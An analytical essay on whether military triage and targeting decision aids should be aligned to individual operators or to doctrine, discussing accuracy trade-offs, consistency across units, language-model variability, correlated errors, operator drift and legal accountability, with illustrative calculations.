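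The same trade-off applies to decision aids. Suppose one aid matches the medic's values in 95% of cases but assesses the facts correctly in only 70%. Another matches the medic's values in 80% of cases and assesses the facts correctly in 90%. If values and facts are independent for each aid, the first gets both right in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of cases and the second in 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. The medic should prefer the second aid, even by their own values. An aid that matches those values in 80% of cases beats the first aid if it assesses the facts correctly in more than about 83%.

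ITM's experiments could not show this trade-off because their prepared scenarios gave the aids the facts. In the field, wrong facts may be a bigger problem than mismatched values. The robots in DARPA's Triage Challenge got 56% of their attempted assessments right, and at that rate an aid that matched the operator's values perfectly would still get nearly half of the cases wrong.

The best argument for matching is that an accurate aid does no good if medics ignore it. Suppose a medic accepts 90% of the closely matching aid's advice but only 50% of the more accurate aid's, whether or not the advice is right. The table shows how often the final decision gets both the facts and the medic's values right. All the numbers are invented.

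| | Medic alone is right in 60% of cases | Medic alone is right in 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Matching aid, accepted in 90% of cases | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| More accurate aid, accepted in 50% of cases | 66.0% | 71.0% |

For the weaker medic, the two aids perform about equally, because the matching aid's greater acceptance makes up for its lower accuracy. For the stronger medic, the matching aid is worse than no aid, because the medic keeps accepting advice that is less reliable than their own judgement. Extra trust therefore helps only when the aid is more reliable than its user.

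*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes combining two models, one that agrees with people to build trust and one that corrects their errors. According to the paper, trust depends especially on agreement in cases where people feel confident. The combination could work well for a medic who knows when to be unsure, but a medic who is confident and wrong would get agreement when correction would be most useful.

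Delegating to an imperfect match can also be justified if the aid can handle more cases than the operator. Suppose a medic has time to sort only 20 of 50 casualties, while an aid can sort all 50. If the aid decides as the medic would in 80% of cases, 40 casualties are sorted as the medic would sort them, instead of 20. Dstl hopes for roughly this benefit. Herrmann's team warns that an aid that acts on more casualties can also harm more of them.

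These findings don't support handing every decision to the aid. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, when values may differ, it is rational for a person to delegate every possible decision only if the aid's preferences match those the person would have after learning what the aid believes and wants. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. An army could reasonably let an aid sort casualties by vital signs while medics decide who gets the last evacuation seat.

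### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would compare an aid aligned to each medic with one aligned to the average experienced medic, one that follows a triage protocol, and no aid. Every aid would use the same language model and have the same legal limits. The medics would know they were dealing with AI and could refuse to delegate. The researchers would settle how to score the profiles before the trial and include some cases where the aid had the facts wrong, to see whether matching made medics less likely to notice the errors.

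The casualties would have to be simulated, because it would be unethical to run the first trial on real ones. Pulse, the physiology simulator used in Kitware's protocol study, could supply them, provided that treatment and evacuation changed who survived. Each group would need about 1,440 simulated casualties to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 80% to 84%. If each medic treated 20, each group would need 72 medics, plus somewhat more because one medic's decisions tend to be similar. The trial would be larger than McVay's, but not impossibly large.

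Since survival isn't the only thing medics care about, the researchers should also record critical errors, waiting times and survivors' expected functioning. They could then show the medics the outcomes and ask which decisions they still endorsed. If medics delegated more to the personal aid and it saved at least as many people as the protocol aid, the case for matching would be strong. If the aid aligned to the average medic did as well as the personal aid, armies could skip the individual profiles. If medics delegated more to the personal aid but more casualties died, their greater trust in it would be a reason not to field it.

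## Consistency across units

Armies have good reasons to want different units to treat the same casualty in the same way, and this consistency is one of the main arguments for aligning aids to doctrine. A trial that counted survivors for each medic would not measure it. But a shared protocol or language model produces less consistency than one might expect, and consistency also has drawbacks.

### Why armies want like cases treated alike

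The most practical reason for consistency is that medics hand their casualties over to other caregivers. *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders and the Identified Factors* explains that responders triage casualties at first contact and may reassess them later, at the scene or on the way to hospital. If one medic tags casualties red freely and another rarely does, the surgeon who receives them all can't tell which red casualties to see first without examining everyone again.

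Fairness to casualties is another reason. A wounded prisoner's chance of a helicopter seat shouldn't depend on which medic happens to reach him. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should get equal chances of it. That view could support a lottery, but it doesn't justify variation among medics, because the odds then come from the medics' attitudes and have nothing to do with the casualties' claims.

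Neighbouring units and allies also plan around each other. A company guarding a bridge needs to know whether the checkpoint up the road will stop a suspicious car or let it through.

### What individual profiles do to consistency

Suppose 30% of medics would give the evacuation seat to the soldier and 70% would give it to the prisoner. The medics of two randomly chosen units would then disagree in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. If three medics assessed the pair in turn, all three would agree in 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of cases.

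These medics would disagree just as often without software, but aids aligned to them would preserve the disagreement, which an army might have hoped to reduce. If the medics delegated decisions to the aids, the disagreement would also extend to casualties whom no medic had assessed.

Legal limits remove only part of the problem. Even with affiliation excluded, a cautious medic and a bold one could differ over whether A's condition has worsened. If 30% of medics are bold and the rest are cautious, the chance that two medics picked at random include one of each is again 42%.

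ITM's supporters can reply that neither unit is making a mistake, and that a stable profile is at least predictable to anyone who knows it. That holds for a colleague who works with one medic every day, but a surgeon who receives casualties from twenty medics can't keep twenty profiles in mind.

### Three raters with one protocol

Doctrine doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Tabletop Application of SALT Triage to 10, 100, and 1000 Pediatric Victims* (2020) tested whether three trained raters using SALT would agree with each other. They categorised 247 injured children from one hospital's records, imagining each child as one of 10, 100 or 1,000 victims.

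The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases where two raters agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Victims in the scenario | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 to 0.36 |

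The researchers had expected agreement to fall because SALT's two judgement questions would put more patients in the minimal and expectant categories. The minimal category did grow, by 27.8% between the first two scenarios and by another 7.0% in the third, but the expectant category stayed about the same size. So the question about minor injuries may have caused much of the disagreement.

Some of the fall could come from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of patients and use only two categories. If each puts half the patients in the minimal category, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If each puts 80% there, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.38, although the raters still agree on 80% of patients. This can't explain the whole result, since agreement was already mediocre with ten victims. Adult combat casualties might produce different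 figures.

Other protocols have mixed records. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, nurses applied a version of the South African Triage Scale to written ambulance cases. Their agreement was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and only 0.47 on whether a case was high or low priority. The study found no link between a nurse's experience or education and the category chosen, so more training might not fix this. In Franc (2024), *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, two disaster medicine specialists applied START to 391 written cases and agreed on 88.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. It probably helped that START leaves less to judgement than SALT, but also that the raters were specialists.

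### Language models that change their answers

Software could remove the differences between raters by applying the protocol itself, but only if it gives the same answer every time, which language models often don't. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used records of 16,107 visits to a German emergency department. In their reproducibility test, the models' outputs varied substantially in 23% of cases. Agreement with the nurses' triage levels ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 on a weighted kappa, and the best result came from prompting a model to work through the triage procedure step by step.

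The problem was worse in 2023, when Franc's team tested GPT-4 on the 391 START cases. Five disaster physicians wrote nine prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on each patient. GPT-4 gave the same tag in all ten runs for 49.3% of prompt-patient pairs, and only 6.9% of patients got the same tag from every prompt on every run.

The team used a method from factory quality control that separates variation caused by a measuring tool from variation caused by the people using it. GPT-4's inconsistency accounted for 14% of the total variation and differences between prompts for about 4%. Most of the rest came from real differences between patients. Accuracy still ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best, so two units that wrote their own prompts could have had aids that differed widely in accuracy.

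Newer models vary less on some tasks. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash twice on a sample of emergency cases with its randomness setting at zero. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice to choose which research records to keep for a review. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using GPT-5.2 for telephone triage. In one, the model only answers questions from a written guideline, and fixed code turns the answers into a recommendation.

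| Source | Test | Runs | Cases where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc | START tags, GPT-4 | 10 | 50.7% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | Telephone triage, GPT-5.2 without a guideline | 10 | 20% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | The same, with the guideline's text in the prompt | 10 | 12% |
| Janiszewski and colleagues | The same, with fixed code applying the guideline | 10 | 6% |
| *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows* | Research records, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8.3% |
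| *EQUITRIAGE* | Emergency triage, Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 0.4% |

The rows with two runs aren't comparable with the rows with ten, because more runs give an answer more chances to change. If a model departs from its usual answer in 5% of runs, its answers will differ 9.5% of the time across two runs and 40% of the time across ten.

The three results for GPT-5.2 can be compared with each other, and they support putting the protocol into code. But they come from a company's test of its own product on 50 cases written to fit the guidelines. On two outside sets of cases, where the descriptions often lacked details the guidelines needed, the product's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 41% and 58%.

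Current models can contradict themselves when the evidence is open to interpretation. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was asked five times in one day whether a blood glucose meter's paperwork met a testing requirement. In two runs, it relied on different studies in the same document and reached opposite conclusions. In the other three, it concluded that it couldn't determine the answer.

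Planning leaves even more room for variation. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, all now old, to advise a president in an invented crisis based on Taiwan. Repeated runs of the same model produced courses of action that had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than the models' built-in randomness. Two staffs that phrased the same commander's intent differently might therefore get different plans.

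### Errors that every post shares

An aid can also be consistently wrong. Without a guideline, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong level of urgency for 12 of the 50 telephone cases in all ten runs. If every aid station used it, they would all make the same mistakes.

Suppose 20 posts each have a similar casualty, and the aid has a 10% chance of error at each post. The expected number of errors is 2 whether the errors are independent or shared by all the posts. The variance is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 if they are independent and 20² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36 if they are shared.

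| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 1.8 | 36 |
| Chance of no errors | 12% | 90% |
| Chance of at least 5 errors | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of 20 errors | practically zero | 10% |

If each error harms one casualty and has no further effect, an army should be indifferent between the two columns. Shared errors are worse when the harm compounds, for example when 20 casualties wrongly tagged red arrive at one surgical team.

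Shared errors also weaken handover as a safeguard, because the second medic to look at the casualty is more likely to miss what the first one missed. If two medics each miss a certain injury 10% of the time, independently, both miss it in 1% of cases. If both rely on the same aid, that figure could be as high as 10%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a related result for hiring. Firms that share an algorithm can make worse choices as a group, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method, because they lose the information from independent assessments.

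An enemy could exploit uniformity as well. The think tank IAPS warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that adversaries may corrupt an aid's training data or feed it misleading inputs. If every checkpoint used the same aid, an attacker who learned at one checkpoint which behaviour the aid treats as harmless could exploit this at all the others. Varying the aids is only a partial defence, since an attacker could look for the weakest checkpoint.

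The main reply is that a shared error is easier to find and has to be corrected only once. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring, where a single algorithm's ranking leads directly to the outcome. In triage, if 20 posts use the same aid and each receives one casualty a week with an injury it misjudges, the same fault appears 20 times a week. With 20 different aids, each fault might appear once a week, and 20 teams would have to fix them.

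This reply depends on someone comparing the aid's recommendations with what happened to the casualties. People often notice errors because two assessments conflict, and a uniform aid removes that warning. Running GPT-5.2 again on those 12 telephone cases would only have made its answers look more reliable. The case for uniformity is therefore much stronger in an army that records outcomes and can update its software quickly.

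Buying aids from several companies would help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that estimates of excess agreement depend on the baseline, since unrelated models will also fail together on hard cases. A casualty with hidden internal bleeding, for example, could mislead any aid. But the posts would still fail together, whether the shared errors came from similarities between the models or from the difficulty of the cases.

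Individual profiles don't provide useful variety either. Twenty aids with different profiles but the same language model would disagree about values while sharing many factual errors. An army would do better with common values and categories, and independent checks of the facts. Combining several models is one way to get those checks. If three aids each err 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote errs in only 2.8% of cases. Hedden and Raghavan think such a combination could match or beat a variety of separate algorithms, though they doubt it is practical. The real gain would be smaller because of the correlations that Kim's team found.

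### Allies with different protocols and rules

In a coalition, some inconsistency is deliberate because national governments write their own rules of engagement, which no software designer can overrule. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO officials have acknowledged that member states are fielding AI systems with different confidence thresholds and operational rules. Kreps describes two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires on the system's recommendation while the other waits for human review, so the two teams miss the best moment to strike and waste fuel.

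Suppose one ally acts when its aid is at least 80% confident that a vehicle is hostile, and another requires 90%. If confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the two will treat a fifth of vehicles differently. Kreps recommends common thresholds across services and coalitions. That would help only if the same stated confidence corresponded to the same accuracy in each aid. Otherwise, two allies with the same 80% threshold could be taking very different risks. In Benning's study, the gap between the models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy averaged about 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 36 for the worst.

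Common thresholds also can't remove legal differences between countries. If one country's rules require human review, its partner's aid should show that the review is coming and how long it usually takes. The partner can then plan for the delay, and it gets most of the predictability it needs without requiring identical decisions.

Medical differences are easier to bridge. Countries and regions use their own mass-casualty triage systems, and researchers have struggled to establish which is best, according to *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage*. An ally's medic could send the casualty's pulse, breathing and response to commands along with the tag, and the receiving unit's aid could use them to work out its own category. The receiving medic would still have to reconsider the answers to SALT's judgement questions. The allies would also need to use the same words for the same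 findings. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common vocabulary for military AI in general.

### Measuring disagreement

Kreps suggests giving identical inputs to several units during exercises and comparing their responses. To find out where the differences come from, the testers should also run each unit's aid several times on every case. They can then calculate how often two runs of the same unit's aid disagree and how often the aids of two different units disagree.

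If each aid departs from its medic's choice in 10% of runs, two runs of the same aid disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. With 30% of medics favouring A, the aids recommend A in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of runs across all units, so aids from two randomly chosen units disagree in 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 45% of cases. The 27-point gap comes from differences between the medics' profiles, and making the software more stable wouldn't remove it. If all the aids followed one protocol and departed from it in 10% of runs, both figures would be 18%.

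Comparing pairs of runs also makes results comparable between studies that use different numbers of runs, which is why Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *Same Patient, Different Order*. They had two small language models each order tests and medicines for the same patients five times. When the larger model ran at its more random setting, its orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 22 of those tasks, all five runs still received the same failing grade. Testers should therefore compare the aids' recommendations as well as their scores.

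For aids aligned to an operator, a tester also needs to know whether alignment makes the aid less stable. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposes an index that covers both:

ACI = ΔC + λΔP

In the index, ΔC is the change in agreement with the target person after alignment, ΔP is the change in agreement between runs, and λ sets how much ΔP counts. When Kohane showed three models examples of his own triage decisions, GPT-4o's agreement with him rose from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.26, but the other two models' agreement fell. The index can hide a trade-off between ΔC and ΔP. With λ = 1, an aid that gains 0.2 in agreement with its medic and loses 0.2 in agreement between runs scores zero, the same as an aid that hasn't changed. An army should therefore look at ΔC and ΔP separately.

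Some test cases should have a known right answer, because twenty units that all chose the same wrong tag would still appear perfectly consistent.

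## How operators' judgement drifts over time

Comparing units' aids during an exercise shows only how much the aids differ that week. Operators' judgement changes over a deployment, so an aid that matched a medic in March may not match the same medic in September.

Operator drift is gradual change in an operator's judgement. It can come from fatigue, stress, learning or moral injury (lasting distress after doing or witnessing something that violates one's values). The aid can also cause drift if the operator comes to rely on it too heavily or loses practice at deciding alone. A profile of the operator can become inaccurate even if the operator stays the same, because answers about a brief ambush may not reliably predict how a medic will decide in the third week of a siege.

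### Whether the attributes are stable

ITM assumes that attributes are stable traits, an assumption Cohn and colleagues call invariance. They allow for behaviour that varies with the situation while the underlying attribute stays the same. In their example, a medic who cares most about the number of survivors starts with the casualties who have the best odds, then turns to more critical ones once enough lives are safe.

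The distinction is sensible, but it makes the assumption hard to test because its supporters could attribute almost any change in behaviour to context. Asking the same people the same questions again under the same conditions is a cleaner test.

Two studies asked lay people to choose which of two invented patients should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 82 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the case. On controversial cases, people in the two experiments departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Few of these changes were accidental selections, since the larger experiment asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials.

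Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and were less consistent on cases with more trade-offs. ITM's probes are hard cases by design, so they are the kind of question people answer least consistently. If a medic gives the usual answer to a probe 85% of the time, two answers on different days will differ in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of cases. An aid that always gives the same recommendation can't match that medic more than 85% of the time.

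Someone who hesitates between two options will give varying answers without drifting toward either, so inconsistency alone doesn't show drift. Keswani's team looked for drift by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The clearest sign of drift came from the 153 people who scored low on both of the study's measures of stability. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for this group increased over time in three of four tests.

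For more than a third of the sample, profiles tended to become outdated within about two weeks. Experienced medics may hold firmer views about casualties than lay people do about kidney patients. ITM could test this by giving medics equivalent probes weeks or months apart.

### Sleep loss, stress and combat

Tired soldiers seem to reason differently about moral questions. Sleep Education (2010) describes a study of 71 Norwegian officer cadets who considered five moral dilemmas when rested and again after five nights of little sleep. The cadets with the most mature moral reasoning relied more on rules when they were tired, while the others changed little. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that the cadets had slept only 2.5 hours a night, and it found a similar but much smaller shift among people on a mild night-work schedule.

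Following rules didn't always help tired people. In a study of 49 West Point cadets doing an information-sorting task with no moral content, moderate sleep loss pushed some of them from a fast, intuitive approach to a slower one based on explicit rules, and their performance fell (UT Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009)).

Other experiments found that judgement changed in different directions. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007) found that 26 healthy adults at an Army laboratory took longer over moral dilemmas after two nights awake. AASM's *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment* reports that William Killgore, one of the researchers, also saw more permissive answers but no decline in morality. A review cited in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* linked sleep loss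 to riskier decisions in 25 of 32 studies, which used tasks such as inflating a virtual balloon for a reward. Acute stress, by contrast, made civilians less utilitarian and more attached to moral norms in experiments reviewed in *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations*.

A designer can't correct for fatigue and stress by subtracting a fixed amount from each attribute, because the same bad week might make one medic stick to the protocol and another take more chances.

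Combat may have longer effects. *Risk propensity and health risk behaviors in U.S. Army soldiers* surveyed 319 members of a combat brigade about a month before they went to Iraq and a month after they returned. The soldiers drank more and drove more recklessly afterwards, especially if they screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder, and they felt more invincible. *Post-Combat Invincibility* (Killgore, Cotting and colleagues, 2008) found that particular combat experiences predicted a greater willingness to take risks. *Effects of prior deployments and perceived resilience on anger trajectories* found that anger also rose between the months before deployment and nine months after it, most in soldiers on their first deployment.

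These surveys give an army reason to doubt that a risk-aversion score taken before a deployment still holds after it. However, none of them tested triage, and a soldier who drives recklessly at home may still be careful with casualties.

### Relying on the aid too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on software, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to follow software that should be followed. If using an aid gradually weakens an operator's own judgement, automation bias should appear in people who work with such aids. So far, experiments with military participants have found little automation bias.

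*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

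The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the analysis seems to include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and keeping that answer wasn't a rejection. The cadets played five easy rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes roughly 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

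Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way. Kahn's team thinks military training may explain why the cadets were better calibrated than the civilians, but the study can't establish this, and the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

The strongest evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments that tested a replica of a real targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes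 in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no automation bias, but he urges caution because this is a single study.

Press reports from the war in Gaza suggested the reverse, with Israeli officers spending only seconds on each target, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. People in an experiment also have less to do than officers in a war, and workload seems to matter. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once with optional automation. Their stated trust didn't predict how much they used the automation, but they followed its prompts more often when their workload was higher. An overworked medic could come to rely more on an aid without trusting it more, and a trust questionnaire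 wouldn't detect the change.

Some people are probably more susceptible than others. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to separate food facts from myths, with an AI they could consult. Those who generally prefer to leave decisions to others consulted the AI more often, spent less time on its explanations and reported relying on it more. ITM's ten attributes don't include this tendency, although it may affect how much an aid changes its user.

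Neither study could show whether people stop checking advice after months of it being good, because Kahn's survey took a median of 12 minutes and the aviators completed four trials. An earlier review that Kahn's team cites gives some reason to expect that they do, since it found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people's reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust in it.

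### A simple feedback model

An invented example shows how an aid could let drift build up. Suppose an operator's judgement is measured on an attribute that runs from 0 to 1, and stress moves it 0.02 further from its starting point each cycle. A cycle might be a week.

Suppose the software refits the aid to the operator every cycle, much as Bhat and Shi's adaptive robot kept learning its user's priorities. The aid then agrees with whatever the operator now thinks, and nothing pulls the operator back:

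dₙ₊₁ = dₙ + 0.02

Now suppose the aid stays at a fixed standard, which is the operator's starting point, and the operator moves a fifth of the way towards it each cycle:

dₙ₊₁ = 0.8 × dₙ + 0.02

The shift stops growing when the pull equals the push, so 0.2 × d = 0.02 and d = 0.1.

| Cycles | Shift if the aid is refitted | Shift if the aid stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
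| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In the evacuation case, suppose the designers haven't excluded affiliation and a medic's affiliation value starts at 0.25. After 14 cycles of refitting, the value passes the switching point of about 0.52, and the aid begins to favour the soldier. With a fixed aid, the value settles at 0.35 and the aid keeps recommending the prisoner.

In this model, refitting the aid to the operator removes the correction for drift, though it doesn't cause the drift. Because the aid keeps matching the operator, its alignment score stays close to perfect throughout, and a developer watching only that score wouldn't notice the drift.

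The fixed standard could be either doctrine or the operator's own profile from before the deployment. Using the profile would keep the aid personal without letting it follow every later change in the operator's judgement. Whether to align the aid to the operator or to doctrine is therefore partly separate from whether to update it.

The result depends heavily on how closely the operator follows the aid. If the operator moves only a twentieth of the way towards it each cycle, the shift eventually settles at 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, and a fixed aid gives little protection. People as wary of software as the Israeli participants might move even less. The model also assumes that stress pushes steadily in one direction, which the sleep studies give little reason to expect.

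### When the change is an improvement

The same arithmetic counts against a fixed aid if the 0.02 per cycle comes from learning. A medic whose judgement should improve by 0.4 over 20 cycles would get stuck at 0.1, because the aid would keep pulling them back towards the judgement they had when they were less experienced.

Experience seems to change how soldiers see a dilemma. In experiments in *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, participants played a commander deciding whether to let civilians fleeing shellfire into a military camp. Civilian participants were about evenly split, but about 80% of military participants refused. They tended to give reasons about the whole deployment and its longer-term consequences, and didn't only cite the rules. Expertise could explain this gap, but the experiments compared different people at one time, so the kind of person who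 joins an army may explain some of it. *Leading the Convoy* also found that military participants perceived a simulated situation differently from civilians and made different decisions, which is another reason for care in applying the kidney studies to medics.

Developers often can't tell from people's choices alone whether a change in their judgement is an improvement. Many of Keswani's steadier participants came to rely more on the patient features they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues argue that an aid should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons to tell the two apart.

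Doctrine can also go out of date. Before CoTCCC simplified its triage method, an aid fixed to the older method would have kept directing medics to formal tools they rarely used.

When a whole unit departs from the written rules together, an army has to compare its members with doctrine, rather than with each other, to see the gap. That comparison doesn't show whether the unit or the doctrine is wrong. The medics who skipped the coloured tags may well have been right, but the troops in Afghanistan who took ordinary behaviour at checkpoints for hostile intent were often wrong. An army can distinguish such cases only by recording what happened afterwards to the casualties or to the people in the car.

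### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Profile taken when rested | Keeps fatigue out of the target | Ignores what the operator learns later |
| Periodic reassessment | Picks up lasting changes | Hours of testing, and small changes stay hidden |
| Alarm when choices leave a band | Watches real decisions between tests | False alarms and missed drift |
| Review by a second person | Judges whether a change makes sense | Another person's time during an emergency |

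Aligning the aid to a profile of the operator when rested takes the least extra work, since ITM's developers have to profile each operator anyway. However, the aid's advice will conflict with exhausted medics' choices when they have the least patience for disagreement. Explaining the conflict could help, for example with a note that the medic chose differently when rested.

Reassessing a medic with 40 probes for each of three types of scenario takes two hours at a minute per probe, so a monthly round for 20 medics takes 40 hours of their combined time. The medics should be rested for it, which is hard to arrange in the period when drift is most likely. They may also remember their old answers. The kidney studies shuffled the order of patients and features to prevent this, but a recognisable battle scenario is harder to disguise.

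For a medic near the middle of the scale, the difference between two 40-probe profiles has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so only a change of about 22 points or more would clearly stand out. In the feedback model, a change that large takes 11 cycles. Developers who update the profile after every smaller change would mostly be responding to noise.

An alarm also has difficulty telling drift from chance. Suppose a rested medic favours one option in 60% of comparable cases, and the software raises an alarm if the share over the last 40 cases differs from this by more than 15 points. The alarm will go off for about 3.5% of medics who haven't changed, or three or four in every 100 checked, and for only about 20% of those who have moved from 60% to 70%. A narrower band would catch more drift but waste more time on false alarms. The band also has to stay centred on the rested profile,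 because if its centre moves with the operator, the alarm will almost never go off.

A second person can ask the medic for reasons, which neither the probes nor the alarm can do. At 30 seconds per review, checking all 50 casualties in a large incident would take 25 minutes. Reviewing only the cases where the medic's decision differs from the rested profile would take about four minutes if they differ 15% of the time. But the reviewer may be just as tired, or may have drifted in the same direction as the rest of the unit. Someone from another unit is less likely to share the drift but is harder to reach, especially if the enemy is jamming the radio.

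## Who is accountable for a recommendation

If nobody notices in time that an operator's judgement has drifted or that a decision aid is wrong, a casualty who could have lived may die, or a missile may hit the wrong building. Someone then has to work out who should be held accountable. The alignment target matters because it determines whose decisions shaped the advice.

### Duties that stay with people

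Much of the legal framework for military AI comes from older law about who is responsible for a decision, as ABC17 News reports. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons, because an object can't have an obligation. The passage is about autonomous weapons, but its reasoning applies at least as well to software that only ranks options.

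A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. At an American court martial, obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. A recommendation isn't an order, so an operator who simply followed an aid can't use this defence. An operator whose superior ordered them to do whatever the aid recommended can use it, but must still refuse a plainly criminal recommendation.

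Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. An aid's recommendation is part of that information. *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines whether killing a civilian by mistake can ever be a crime. One of its examples is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon admitted the strike was a "tragic mistake" and punished nobody.

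In its 2003 Galić judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough to make an attack on civilians a crime, but that ordinary carelessness was not. On that view, an officer who dismissed a warning about old data is in much more legal danger than one who never saw a warning.

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander over crimes that subordinates committed. It has three elements:

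1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The commander knew about the crime or should have known. Some courts require that the commander had information that gave notice of it.
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or punish it.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If a medic reasonably follows bad advice, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander may still be directly at fault, for example for ordering medics to rely on an aid that had failed its tests.

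A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war, and owes reparation for them, even if no one can identify a guilty individual. State responsibility covers some cases that criminal law doesn't reach, but an army can't learn from it whose work to correct.

### When someone follows the advice and it proves wrong

Operators always answer for their own carelessness. The table shows who else should answer, depending on what went wrong.

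| Alignment target | What went wrong | Who else should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's profile | The profile misdescribes the operator | The people who measured it and approved its use |
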